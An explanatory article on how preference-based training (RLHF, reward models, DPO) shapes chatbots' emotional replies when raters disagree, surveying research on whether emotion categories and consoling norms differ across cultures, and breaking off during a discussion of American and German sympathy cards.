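# Training AI emotional responses when people and cultures disagree about emotion

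## How a language model is trained on human judgements of emotional replies

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn language by predicting text. This alone does not determine how a chatbot should answer someone who is frightened or grieving. Developers settle that in a later stage of training, in which people judge the model's replies and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones they preferred. The result is the model's affective behaviour, which is how it recognises, names and responds to feelings in a conversation. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, cite surveys in which a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support and 52% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 regularly used it as a conversation partner. The people who judge the replies disagree with one another, but the usual methods turn their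 judgements into a single model for everybody.

In a hypothetical example, a user writes that their father died last week. Reply P offers comfort and turns to good memories of him. Reply N focuses on the loss and doesn't try to lighten it. A developer shows both replies to 100 raters (people who label texts or judge a model's replies, also called annotators), and 70 of them prefer P. The raters come from two groups, such as two cultures or two generations.

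| | Prefer P | Prefer N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Group B | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| All raters | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Most of group B seem to hold a different response norm from most of group A. A response norm is a shared expectation about how one should reply to another person's feelings. Somebody has to decide what the model learns from this table, and much of that decision is built into the mathematics of training.

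### From judgements to replies

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes it in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to read a message and a reply and output a single score. Finally, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

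So the raters take no part in the final step of training. Their judgement of replies to the bereaved user affects replies to other grieving users only through the reward model, which has to generalise from the pairs it was trained on to messages no rater read. The raters were about 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, who agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons across a broad mix of tasks. The paper acknowledges that they were not the users who wrote the prompts, and so could misread what a user wanted.

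Collections of emotional replies are smaller. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, took emotional-support conversations with human users, had several strong models reply at the same point in each, and showed annotators the anonymous replies in random pairs. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided the winner, which gave 2,800 pairs. Instead of training an ordinary reward model, they used the pairs to train a generator of scoring rubrics, which then supplied the reward. A 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote look the same in the resulting data.

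An ordinary reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly always this is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a message x and two replies y₁ and y₂,

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives each reply an even chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives the first reply a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten points to the score of every reply to a message would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the margin.

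Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Write y⁺ for the reply a rater chose and y⁻ for the one the rater passed over. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is then

L = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss is close to zero when the model already scores the chosen reply far above the rejected one. When the model scores the rejected reply higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

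The formula has one function r and no term for the rater. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind it: each reply's worth is its score plus random noise, and the reply with the higher worth in a given comparison wins. The formula therefore treats a rater in group B who chooses N out of conviction the same as a rater in group A who was tired and clicked the wrong button. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators sincerely disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences, much as an election does, instead of measuring something they all perceive, though nobody has openly chosen the voting rule.

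The fitted model also can't be used to determine whether a split vote came from two camps with firm views or from a single population in which everyone wavers. Seventy votes for P and thirty for N fit both explanations equally well. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more replies.

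Now the score has to change what the model writes. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, and one can think of it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible replies y to a message x. Let π₀ be the model as it stood before this stage. The training objective is to

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The average is over messages and the policy's own replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) and equals zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring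 replies.

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the expression for P by the expression for N removes Z and shows what happens to the two replies in the grief example:

π\*(P) / π\*(N) = [ π₀(P) / π₀(N) ] · exp( (r(P) − r(N)) / β ).

Training multiplies the odds of a mourner receiving P rather than N by a factor that depends on the reward margin and β. Suppose the margin is 0.5, a mild preference. With β at 1, the factor is about 1.6. With β at 0.1, it is about 148, and N almost disappears. A developer who never looks at the raters' disagreement can therefore determine its practical effect by setting β for reasons unrelated to grief. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy. (Their β is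 the inverse of the one used here, so in their notation a larger β gives the reward more influence over the policy.) With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring reply, an outcome Raheja and Pochhi discuss as preference collapse. The size of the margin between P and N depends on how the 100 votes enter the loss.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the equation for π\* the other way round, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). A policy thus implies a reward. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward term Z, which is the same for both replies, cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

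L = − average of log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger step when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. "Direct Preference Optimization" reports that the model can degenerate without this weighting. DPO is simpler than the three-step procedure and takes less computation, because the model doesn't need to generate new replies during training. It changes little about how disagreement between raters is handled, because it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption of one reward for everyone. If a rater in group A votes for P and a rater in group B votes for N, their votes push the same probabilities in opposite directions.

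Rewards can also come from sources other than human choices. *RLVER* (2025) uses the final emotion score of a simulated user, and *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from a language model acting as judge.

### Three kinds of judgement

The procedure above uses choices between two replies. Researchers studying emotion and language models also collect labels for the emotion in a message and ratings of a single reply, and people often mistakenly apply a finding about one of these kinds of data to another.

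An emotion label records what a rater thinks a message expresses. The rater picks from a list of categories such as anger or grief. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, using 27 categories plus "neutral", and then had six outsiders label each post. The outsiders' majority labels matched the users' own labels poorly. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Raters can answer only with a category from the list, so someone who sees in the bereaved user's message a feeling the list doesn't include must choose the nearest category or give up. Researchers can at least check a label by asking the person who wrote the message what they felt.

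A quality rating puts one reply on a scale. Festor and colleagues had participants read relationship advice and rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee". Participants didn't have to name the state, but they could hardly judge whether the author had detected it without some idea of what it was, so their ratings depended on an emotion category that was never recorded. In *PERM*, Wang and colleagues make the category explicit by using a rubric to score whether the reply's author recognised the other person's emotional state, with frustration given as an example.

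Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variance in scores, while differences between the texts accounted for only 19% to 22%. Some people give fives more readily than others, so raters can differ in their scores even when they would put the texts in the same order. The variance between raters therefore does not all reflect disagreement about emotion.

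Emotion categories affect pairwise preferences, even though raters only choose the better of two replies and don't have to name an emotion. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a language model that played someone in trouble, such as a person whose family member had died. Independent raters later compared pairs of these conversations and chose the more empathic one. The researchers also sorted the participants' messages by theme and found that naming emotions was a recurring move. A reply that tells the mourner how heartbroken they must be will please a rater who reads heartbreak in the mourner's message, but may irritate one who reads numbness.

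The response norm also affects the rater's choice, which makes pairwise data hard to interpret. One rater may prefer N because she reads despair where others read ordinary sorrow. Another may read ordinary sorrow, as others do, but prefer N because she thinks it wrong to cheer up the newly bereaved. The data set records "N over P" for both. A better emotion classifier might change the first rater's mind, but not the second's, since she already reads the emotion as others do.

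Converting one kind of judgement into another is risky. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of replies with direct rankings of the same replies and found that the two methods could give contradictory preferences for about 60% of the data. Ties seem to explain part of this, because people called two replies equal in 40.8% of cases when rating and 30.9% when ranking. When the ratings favoured one reply, they matched the ranking more than half the time.

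People who rate or rank replies are also usually bystanders, and a mourner may not share their taste. In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy in language models, annotators judged replies on behalf of characters unlike themselves and fell into stereotyped role-play. The paper notes that the same reply can comfort one person and patronise another. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for empathy. They similarly argued that there is no universal standard for a good empathetic reply and that annotators would drift towards their own preferences. They therefore had a language model infer what each user would want and generate the graded replies, then asked the original annotators to verify the results.

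### Votes and minorities

A developer with several judgements of the same pair can prepare them for training in three main ways. A majority label keeps the option that most annotators chose and discards the other votes, so the grief example becomes "P is better". Fang and colleagues describe this as the standard treatment of split votes. A soft label records the share of annotators behind each option, here 0.7 for P and 0.3 for N. A perspectivist approach models individuals or groups separately, so the system has to predict what a particular annotator would choose. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on this task, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

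Arguments about which treatment is fairest tend to use the word "minority" in two senses. Group B is a demographic minority because it contains 30 of the 100 raters, whatever they think about grief. The raters who chose N are a minority in their judgement, and there are also 30 of them. 23 people are in both minorities. The other seven who chose N are from the majority group, and the other seven members of Group B agree with most raters.

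In real data the overlap may be much weaker. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text. Overall agreement between annotators was 63% to 71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. The gap is much larger in the grief example, where agreement is about 79% within groups and 29% between them. That example makes the arithmetic easy to follow but should not be treated as typical. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result. Telling a model an annotator's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions of that person's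 judgements, while training it on the person's own past annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

Other evidence suggests that demographics do matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) looked at texts on which annotators of toxicity and hate speech had split into opposing camps, and found the split linked to the annotators' ethnicity in all but one data set. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reports that race helps to predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education do not. These findings are compatible with the small percentages. Wang and colleagues explain that individual quirks obscure a small, consistent demographic difference when predicting one person's judgement, but averaging over a group cancels out the quirks and reveals the difference. Most of this evidence concerns offensive language, though. The link between group and judgement could be stronger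 for mourning, where religions and families teach explicit rules, or it could be weaker.

A chatbot user's own judgements of emotional replies matter more directly to them than the group they belong to. For training purposes, a minority user is someone whose judgements differ systematically from those of most annotators. A member of group A who wants N when their father dies is such a user, but a system that adapted its replies to group membership would send them P.

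## Whether emotion categories are the same across cultures

A developer who translates a list of emotion categories and gives it to raters in several countries assumes that the categories mean the same thing in each country. Psychologists have argued about that assumption for more than fifty years. A rater who marks a frightened message as angry has probably misread it if the assumption is right, but may have correctly applied a category that the developer doesn't share if it is wrong.

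Most of the research is about faces, and less of it is about words. Chatbots mostly deal with written messages, so even proof that people everywhere recognise a scowl would not show that they label an angry email the same way.

### What the theories claim

Paul Ekman, the American psychologist most closely associated with basic emotion theory, recalled in *An argument for basic emotions* (1992) that he had once thought that a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant was enough to tell emotions apart and that people learn from their culture what facial expressions mean. He changed his mind because of his own data. The theory he came to defend holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, usually given as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each with its own facial expression.

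The theory allows for exceptions. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, who are critics of the theory, summarize it fairly in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021). In their summary, people don't scowl every time they are angry, but they scowl in anger often enough, and at other times rarely enough, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl. The theory explains cultural differences through what Ekman called display rules, which Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* defines as rules people learn while growing up about when, how and to whom they may show emotion. On this view, a culture can lead people to hide or exaggerate anger, but the underlying anger is the same everywhere.

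Lisa Feldman Barrett, Maria Gendron, Kristen Lindquist and others reject the idea of a shared core. In their theory of constructed emotion, the brain is always regulating the body, and a person feels the result as more or less pleasant and more or less worked up. The brain makes sense of that state with concepts the person has learned from other people, such as "anger". Instances of anger don't need to share a facial expression or a heart rate. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, suggest that instances are often united by a goal, which changes with the situation. The goal might be winning a negotiation, looking powerful under threat, or belonging to a group that is acting together. Evolution still matters in this account because it produced a brain that learns emotion concepts from its surroundings.

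Two other positions fall between these. In Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's semantic space theory, specific emotions are still the basic units and cultures share most of them, but there are many more than six, and they shade into one another. An experience is then a point in a space with many dimensions, perhaps between awe and fear. The cultural evolution view is closer to constructionism. Its supporters think that groups inherit emotion concepts, borrow them from neighbours and change them over time, but that all humans share the underlying bodily processes. This helps explain why two societies might have similar concepts of anger even though nobody is born with one.

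### Matching faces and naming them

The classic evidence for universality comes from people who matched photographs of faces to emotion words. Ekman's *Facial Expressions* (1999) collects results from 21 literate countries, ten of them non-Western, where viewers picked one word from a list of six to ten. A majority picked the predicted word in every country for happiness, sadness and disgust, in 20 countries for surprise, in 19 for fear and in 18 for anger. In the six exceptions, the predicted word was still the most common choice. Some of this work was independent because the theorist Silvan Tomkins advised both Ekman and Carroll Izard on their studies without telling either about the other. Ekman (1993) called this an unwelcome surprise that helped the science.

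Viewers in all 21 countries might have learned these expressions from films and magazines, so in 1967 Ekman went to the South Fore of Papua New Guinea. Most of them had met few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph. A translator told each person a short story and asked them to point to the face that matched it. In the sadness story, someone's child has died. In the fear story, someone sits alone and unarmed in a house while a wild pig stands in the doorway.

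Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* gives the results of Ekman's study of the Fore. Adults chose from three photographs, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. They picked the happy face 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the other two photographs, the angry face 82% to 87% and the sad face 69% to 87%. They picked the fearful face 64% to 87% of the time when the alternatives didn't include a surprised face, but only 28% to 52% when they did. In the set with the lowest score, Penn State reports, 67% of adults chose the surprised face instead. Ekman also filmed Fore people posing the emotions in the stories, and Americans who watched the films identified the emotions, except that they also confused fear with surprise.

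An earlier experiment with the Fore, published in 1969, used emotion words instead of stories, and its results were less clear. Of the participants tested in the Fore language, 56% called the sad face angry. Ekman later wrote that it would be evidence against universality if most people in one culture saw one emotion in a face and most people in another culture saw a different one, and that this had never happened in the 21 literate countries. The Fore answers for the sad face seem to be an example of such a disagreement.

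In *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, his final report to the US defence agency that paid for the research, Ekman (1972) declared the issue "conclusively settled". He thought the main remaining problem was to discover how cultures add an overlay that can conceal the universal expressions.

His critics focus on the method. A participant who must match a face to a word or story from a short list can give the "right" answer without having the category in question, either by elimination or by choosing the least bad option. If a smile is the only pleasant face on offer, anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will find it, even without a concept of happiness. A person who hears that someone is looking at something unexpected may choose the face with wide eyes because people widen their eyes to look. Gendron and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers invented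 emotion categories and vocal sounds, and this kind of task made them appear universal.

Ekman gave two answers to this forced-choice objection. His first was that if the words on the list had nothing to do with the faces, people would have disagreed as widely as if they had been choosing among nonsense syllables, and they didn't. This rules out meaningless words, but people sorting faces only by pleasantness wouldn't answer at random either. His second answer is better. Several researchers had let people use their own words, including Izard in four Western countries and a team that worked in Malaysia and with the Temuan, an aboriginal group there, and the words people chose were similar across cultures. Ekman also cited a study by his main critic, James Russell, in which Canadians, Greeks and Japanese people described photographs freely. Across six emotions and three cultures, the most frequent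 answer was the predicted word in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the Japanese group, who most often called the fearful face surprised. However, the most frequent answer may still fall well short of a majority, and most of these participants lived in societies with shared mass media.

Gendron and colleagues used free labelling with the Hadza, a people in northern Tanzania who lived largely by hunting and gathering. Fewer than about 150 adults were available in 2016, and 43 of them took part, along with 45 Americans. Participants saw photographs of six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Hadza named the expected emotion 24% of the time and the Americans 73%.

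| Face | Expected word | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | anger | 67% | 69% |
| Smile | happiness | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes | surprise | 15% | 76% |
| Pout | sadness | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | fear | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | disgust | 0% | 69% |

The two groups' results match only for anger, in the first row, but that doesn't show that anger is universal. The Hadza also used their word for anger for 26% of the pouts, 21% of the gasps and 17% of the wrinkled noses, while Americans almost never used "anger" for any face but the scowl. About half of the Hadza answers described an action, such as crying or looking, compared with 6% of American answers. The Hadza were more likely to describe a pouting face as "crying" than as "sad".

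In a second experiment, 54 Hadza adults and 48 Americans heard a story that included an emotion word and chose between two faces. When the wrong face differed from the right one in both pleasantness and arousal, the Hadza had an estimated 80% chance of choosing correctly and the Americans 90%. When the faces were alike in both, as a scowl and a fearful gasp are, the estimates were 64% for the Hadza and 87% for the Americans. Most of the Hadza's success above the 50% expected from guessing therefore seems to have come from telling good feelings from bad. Hadza with no schooling and little Swahili did clearly better than chance only at picking out the fearful face.

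Defenders of basic emotions can object to some of the Hadza study's methods. Ekman had long allowed that poor photographs, bad translations or an unfamiliar task could lower agreement without refuting universality. The study's photographs had passed a screening in which at least 75% of American raters saw the intended emotion, which gave the American participants an advantage. Gendron and colleagues also counted only 21 clear references to mental states in a Hadza dictionary, and a person who lacks a handy word for disgust can't offer it, whatever they see. The second experiment answers some of these objections, because nobody had to produce a word and the gap between the groups remained. The researchers concede that the Hadza may have been less used to such tasks and that comparing two cultures can't identify which feature of culture causes a difference.

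Researchers have found similar results outside the Hadza. Gendron and colleagues count eleven experiments on emotion perception in small-scale societies published between 2008 and their own study. Four supported universality, and three of those used matching tasks. The other seven found substantial variation. Boston College reports that villagers on the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea saw the gasping face as a threat, and that local artefacts dating back to the 19th century portray it that way. Gendron and colleagues also say that the Fore had dealt with settlers and missionaries for longer than the phrase "visually isolated" suggests. Ekman declared the question settled in 1972, but *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) lists universal facial expressions among the field's "zombie ideas".

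### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Nearly all the photographs in these experiments show people posing. People may have learned to recognize a posed face as a symbol, like a drawn smiley, whether or not anyone makes that face when they feel the emotion. So agreement about posed faces can't establish what faces people make when they are angry.

Le Mau and colleagues tested how closely professional actors' expressions match the textbook ones. They used 604 published photographs of actors who had each been given a detailed scenario, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. One group of participants rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, without seeing the faces, and trained coders recorded the actors' muscle movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with their predicted expressions at even a moderate rate, which the researchers defined as 40%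 to 69% of cases. Anger did not, although it had 128 scenarios, more than any other category. The expressions were still posed, but having the actors respond to a situation instead of the word "anger" was enough to make them depart from the stereotype.

Studies of the facial expressions people produce are rarer. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, found 21 articles from five decades that compared cultures. They conclude that people produce expressions in largely the same way everywhere, with cultural differences that depend on whether the expressions are spontaneous or posed. Among 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics, faces in victory and defeat were similar across cultures. But when 30 students from Quebec and Gabon posed emotions, the two groups used different muscles for several of them.

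Some of the studies of spontaneous expression show the influence of culture. In one, Japanese and American students watched stressful films. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students hid their feelings with a smile while the Americans kept showing theirs, which is roughly what display rules would lead us to expect. In another, three-year-old girls adopted from China by American families showed more disgust than girls growing up in China.

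The review's conclusion favours the basic emotion side, but some of the evidence for it is weak. When an experimenter held down the arms of 46 American and Japanese infants, both groups showed the same types of expression, but a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference. Basic emotion theory also claims that particular emotions go with particular faces, which similarity across cultures doesn't establish. In a study of 72 American, Japanese and Chinese babies, researchers found no clear link between particular emotions and particular faces in any group, and no distinct face for anger in any of the three countries.

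Gallant and colleagues also point out that if East Asian viewers do worse than Western ones at recognizing emotions in a set of photographs, the cause might be how they see faces, or the photographs might show expressions produced under Western display rules. A researcher can't tell which without knowing how the expressions were produced.

### Reactions to 2,185 videos

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tried to address both problems by collecting a large amount of data. They showed people 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, pranks and landscapes, and recorded 45,231 reactions by webcam. The 1,332 participants who answered in English came mostly from North America and Europe, and 61 answered in Japanese. Participants reported their feelings by choosing any of 34 emotion categories and rating the intensity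 of each from 1 to 100. The study therefore provides separate evidence about reported experience and facial expressions.

For reported experience, the researchers asked how many distinct kinds of feeling the two language groups had in common. Let X be a table of the average English-language ratings, with a row for each video and a column for each emotion, and let Y be the same table for the Japanese ratings. The method looks for a set of weights α on the emotions that makes

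Cov(Xα, Yα)

as large as possible, with α held to length one. The result is a blend of emotions that rises and falls across the videos in the same way in both groups. The procedure then looks for another blend at right angles to those already found, and so on, and keeps only those that also appear in the ratings of participants left out of the calculation. At least 21 passed. They include anger, sadness, awkwardness, relief and "empathic pain". The videos did not fall into 21 separate clusters, because many of them evoked mixtures.

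Several emotion categories, including fear, sadness and amusement, had correlations above 0.9 between English and Japanese speakers after a correction for noise. The correlation was 0.74 for ratings of pleasantness and near zero for ratings of arousal. Cowen and colleagues take this as evidence that specific emotions are more basic than pleasantness and arousal, while constructionists hold the reverse. The arousal result might also mean that the two groups understood the question differently.

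A problem similar to the forced-choice objection applies here. Participants could choose as many categories as they liked, but the researchers had taken the 34 categories from earlier work in English and translated them into Japanese. Any feeling that only Japanese speakers distinguish was missing from the list, so it couldn't have shown up as a difference.

Facial expressions at first seemed to differ much more. The researchers trained a statistical model on American expressions to predict what people felt about each video. When they applied it to Japanese faces, the correlation was only 0.01. They then rescaled the measurements within each country by subtracting the average intensity of each expression and dividing by its spread, and the correlation rose to 0.67. For a model trained on Japanese expressions and applied to American ones, rescaling raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.61.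 The Japanese participants seem to have made similar but smaller facial movements. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe. Cowen and colleagues calculate that after rescaling, the two countries shared 81% of the variation in what expressions mean, up from 16%.

They read this as support for display rules over constructionism, and for this pair of cultures the result is hard to explain otherwise. But the 81% is a share of what a model trained and tested in the same country could explain. Squaring the correlations shows that, even after rescaling, one country's model accounted for roughly 37% to 45% of the variation in average feeling in the other. The averages also hide individual differences. Of the part of reported experience that faces could explain, about 70% was particular to the individual and not shared with others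 in either country. Facial expressions distinguished only 12 kinds of experience and did not distinguish anger from sadness.

The study has weaknesses as evidence of spontaneous expression in Japan. Participants were told to react expressively, so that others could understand their feelings, because people in the pilot had held back. The Japanese evidence comes from 61 online workers who watched about 274 videos each. The paper's affiliations include Hume AI, which builds software to interpret emotional expression. The study compared faces mainly between Japan and the United States, two rich and literate societies, so its findings don't contradict those from the Hadza.

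### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) examines vocabularies rather than faces. It uses colexification, in which a language has one word for two concepts. Persian *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while *dard*, in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. Languages tend to colexify concepts that their speakers find similar, so Persian speakers may see grief as closer to regret, while Dargwa speakers may see it as closer to anxiety.

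The researchers gathered such cases for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they drew a network with the concepts as points and shared words as links, and a computer sorted each network into clusters of closely linked concepts. They compared the families using an index that is 1 when two families have identical clusters and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 in the same analysis of colours, which languages are known to divide up differently. A stricter analysis, limited to clusters that matched better than chance, raised the averages to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours.

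Anger, for example, was linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to hate, "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian languages, which stretch from Madagascar to Polynesia. Language families that are geographically closer tended to have more similar networks. This fits the cultural evolution view, since neighbouring languages borrow words from each other and often share ancestors. Majid, in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, notes that English borrowed *schadenfreude* from German, while *rue* and the German *Reue*, both words for remorse, descend from a common source.

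The variation had limits. Jackson and colleagues asked 200 people online to rate the 24 concepts on six scales, including pleasantness, physiological activation, dominance and sociability, and tested which scales best predicted the clusters. Pleasantness was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and activation in the other six. Few languages put pleasant and unpleasant emotions under one word, though some Austronesian languages do so with pity and love. Constructionists had predicted this structure, but it seems to conflict with the arousal ratings in the video study. The two results may still be compatible, because languages could all separate calm feelings from agitated ones even if viewers in Japan and the West disagree about how agitating a given video is.

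Majid raises two problems with the data. Linguists who describe small languages often collect word lists by asking for translations from a regional common language, and they tend to work in one part of the world, so some of the similarity between neighbouring languages may come from the linguists. The method also treats grief and regret as two concepts that share one name in Persian, but Persian speakers may have a single concept. If so, languages differ more than Jackson and colleagues found. Majid adds that the study shows how people conceptualise emotions in language, not necessarily how they feel them. A basic emotion theorist could therefore accept all its results and still maintain that anger is the same experience everywhere.

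### What "anger" means as a label

Researchers in this debate agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. They all accept that biology and culture both contribute to emotion, and that cultures differ in how strongly people show their feelings and in front of whom. They agree that people express a single emotion with many facial expressions even within one culture, although they dispute how many. They also agree that people from very different societies can usually tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one. Even researchers who expect universal emotions allow for translated emotion words that don't quite match. Ekman listed poor translation among his technical problems, and Cowen and colleagues adjusted their models for it.

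The disagreement that remains after those allowances affects how a developer should understand a label. Suppose a user writes that his brother sold their late father's house without telling him, and some raters label the message "anger" while others label it "sadness".

If basic emotion theory is right, the user is in some definite emotional state or mixture of states, and a rater's label is an imperfect measurement of it. The rater can get it wrong through carelessness, a bad translation or ignorance of the display rules in the user's culture. Using more raters, or raters who know that culture, should make the labels more accurate. A developer could pool answers from several countries and keep the majority label without losing much information.

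Constructionists hold that "anger" is a local convention. On this view, a rater's label of "anger" means that people with the rater's upbringing would classify the message under their word for anger. In other communities, the closest word might also cover envy or hate. Adding raters from the same community makes the estimate of that community's convention more precise, but including other communities mixes several conventions, and the majority label then reflects the convention of whichever group supplied the most raters. The developer would therefore have to record who the raters were and which language they worked in.

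In semantic space theory, "anger" names a region in a continuous space. This message may lie between anger and sadness, and raters who pick different words for it may still read it the same way. A developer who took this view would let each rater mark several emotions and give each an intensity, as Cowen and colleagues did. Counting votes for single words is a poor substitute, because here too a split vote could come either from two groups who read the message differently or from raters who share one mixed reading.

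None of the four large studies asked people in different cultures to label written messages, so they can't settle which description fits a chatbot's training data. The evidence on words is closest to this task, and it gives developers good reason not to assume that "anger" and its dictionary translation apply to the same messages. The evidence on faces suggests that the measurement view will do least harm with coarse distinctions, such as joy against distress, and among people who share schooling and media. It is weakest at separating similar emotions like anger and sadness. A developer who keeps each rater's language and every emotion the rater marked can still use any of the three theories later, but one who keeps only the majority label has in effect chosen the first.

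## What counts as a good emotional reply in different cultures

Suppose psychologists settled the dispute over emotion categories, and every rater agreed that the user whose father died last week feels sad. The raters would still have to choose between reply P, which turns to good memories, and reply N, which stays with the loss. Write e for the emotion they all read in the message, and gᵢ(e, y) for how good rater i thinks reply y is for someone who feels e. In Bradley-Terry form,

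Pr(rater i prefers P) = σ( gᵢ(e, P) − gᵢ(e, N) ).

If raters agree on emotion categories, e is fixed, but gᵢ still depends on each rater's norm for how to respond. Perfect emotion labels could therefore leave the 70–30 vote unchanged. The most direct evidence of this kind of disagreement comes from research on sympathy cards.

### Sympathy cards in two countries

*Focusing on the negative* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2014) reports four studies comparing how Americans and Germans console the bereaved. Koopmann-Holm's Stanford dissertation, *The negative feelings that people want to avoid* (2013), reports the data behind most of this work in more detail.

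She asked students in both countries where they would buy a sympathy card, then collected the cards those shops and their suppliers sold, 198 American and 246 German. A computer program counted the words, and two coders who didn't know the hypotheses judged the messages and pictures.

| | American cards | German cards |
|---|---|---|
| Words about sadness or death | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Words about positive feelings or optimism | 3.5% | 1.4% |
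| Cards picturing something dying, such as shrivelled leaves | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| Cards picturing something living | 66.2% | 35.0% |

The word counts should be interpreted carefully because the average American sympathy card had 39 words and the average German card only ten, so a single mournful word made up a tenth of a typical German card. But the pictures, which don't depend on length, differ in the same direction. Even after Koopmann-Holm adjusted for length, American cards were less likely to acknowledge grief and more likely to offer encouragement. Cards for new babies showed no such difference between the countries, so American cards are not more cheerful on every occasion.

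Shops stock the cards that companies expect to sell, which may not be the ones a particular person would choose. Koopmann-Holm therefore asked 97 European American and 93 German students to imagine that an acquaintance's father had just died. They saw three pairs of cards, with one card in each pair focused on the loss and the other on memories or healing. *The Cultural Shaping of Compassion*, a later handbook chapter by Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, and Stanford News (2015) both report that participants were also to imagine the acquaintance as very sad. The instructions printed in the dissertation mention only the death, but most people would assume the acquaintance was sad without being told.

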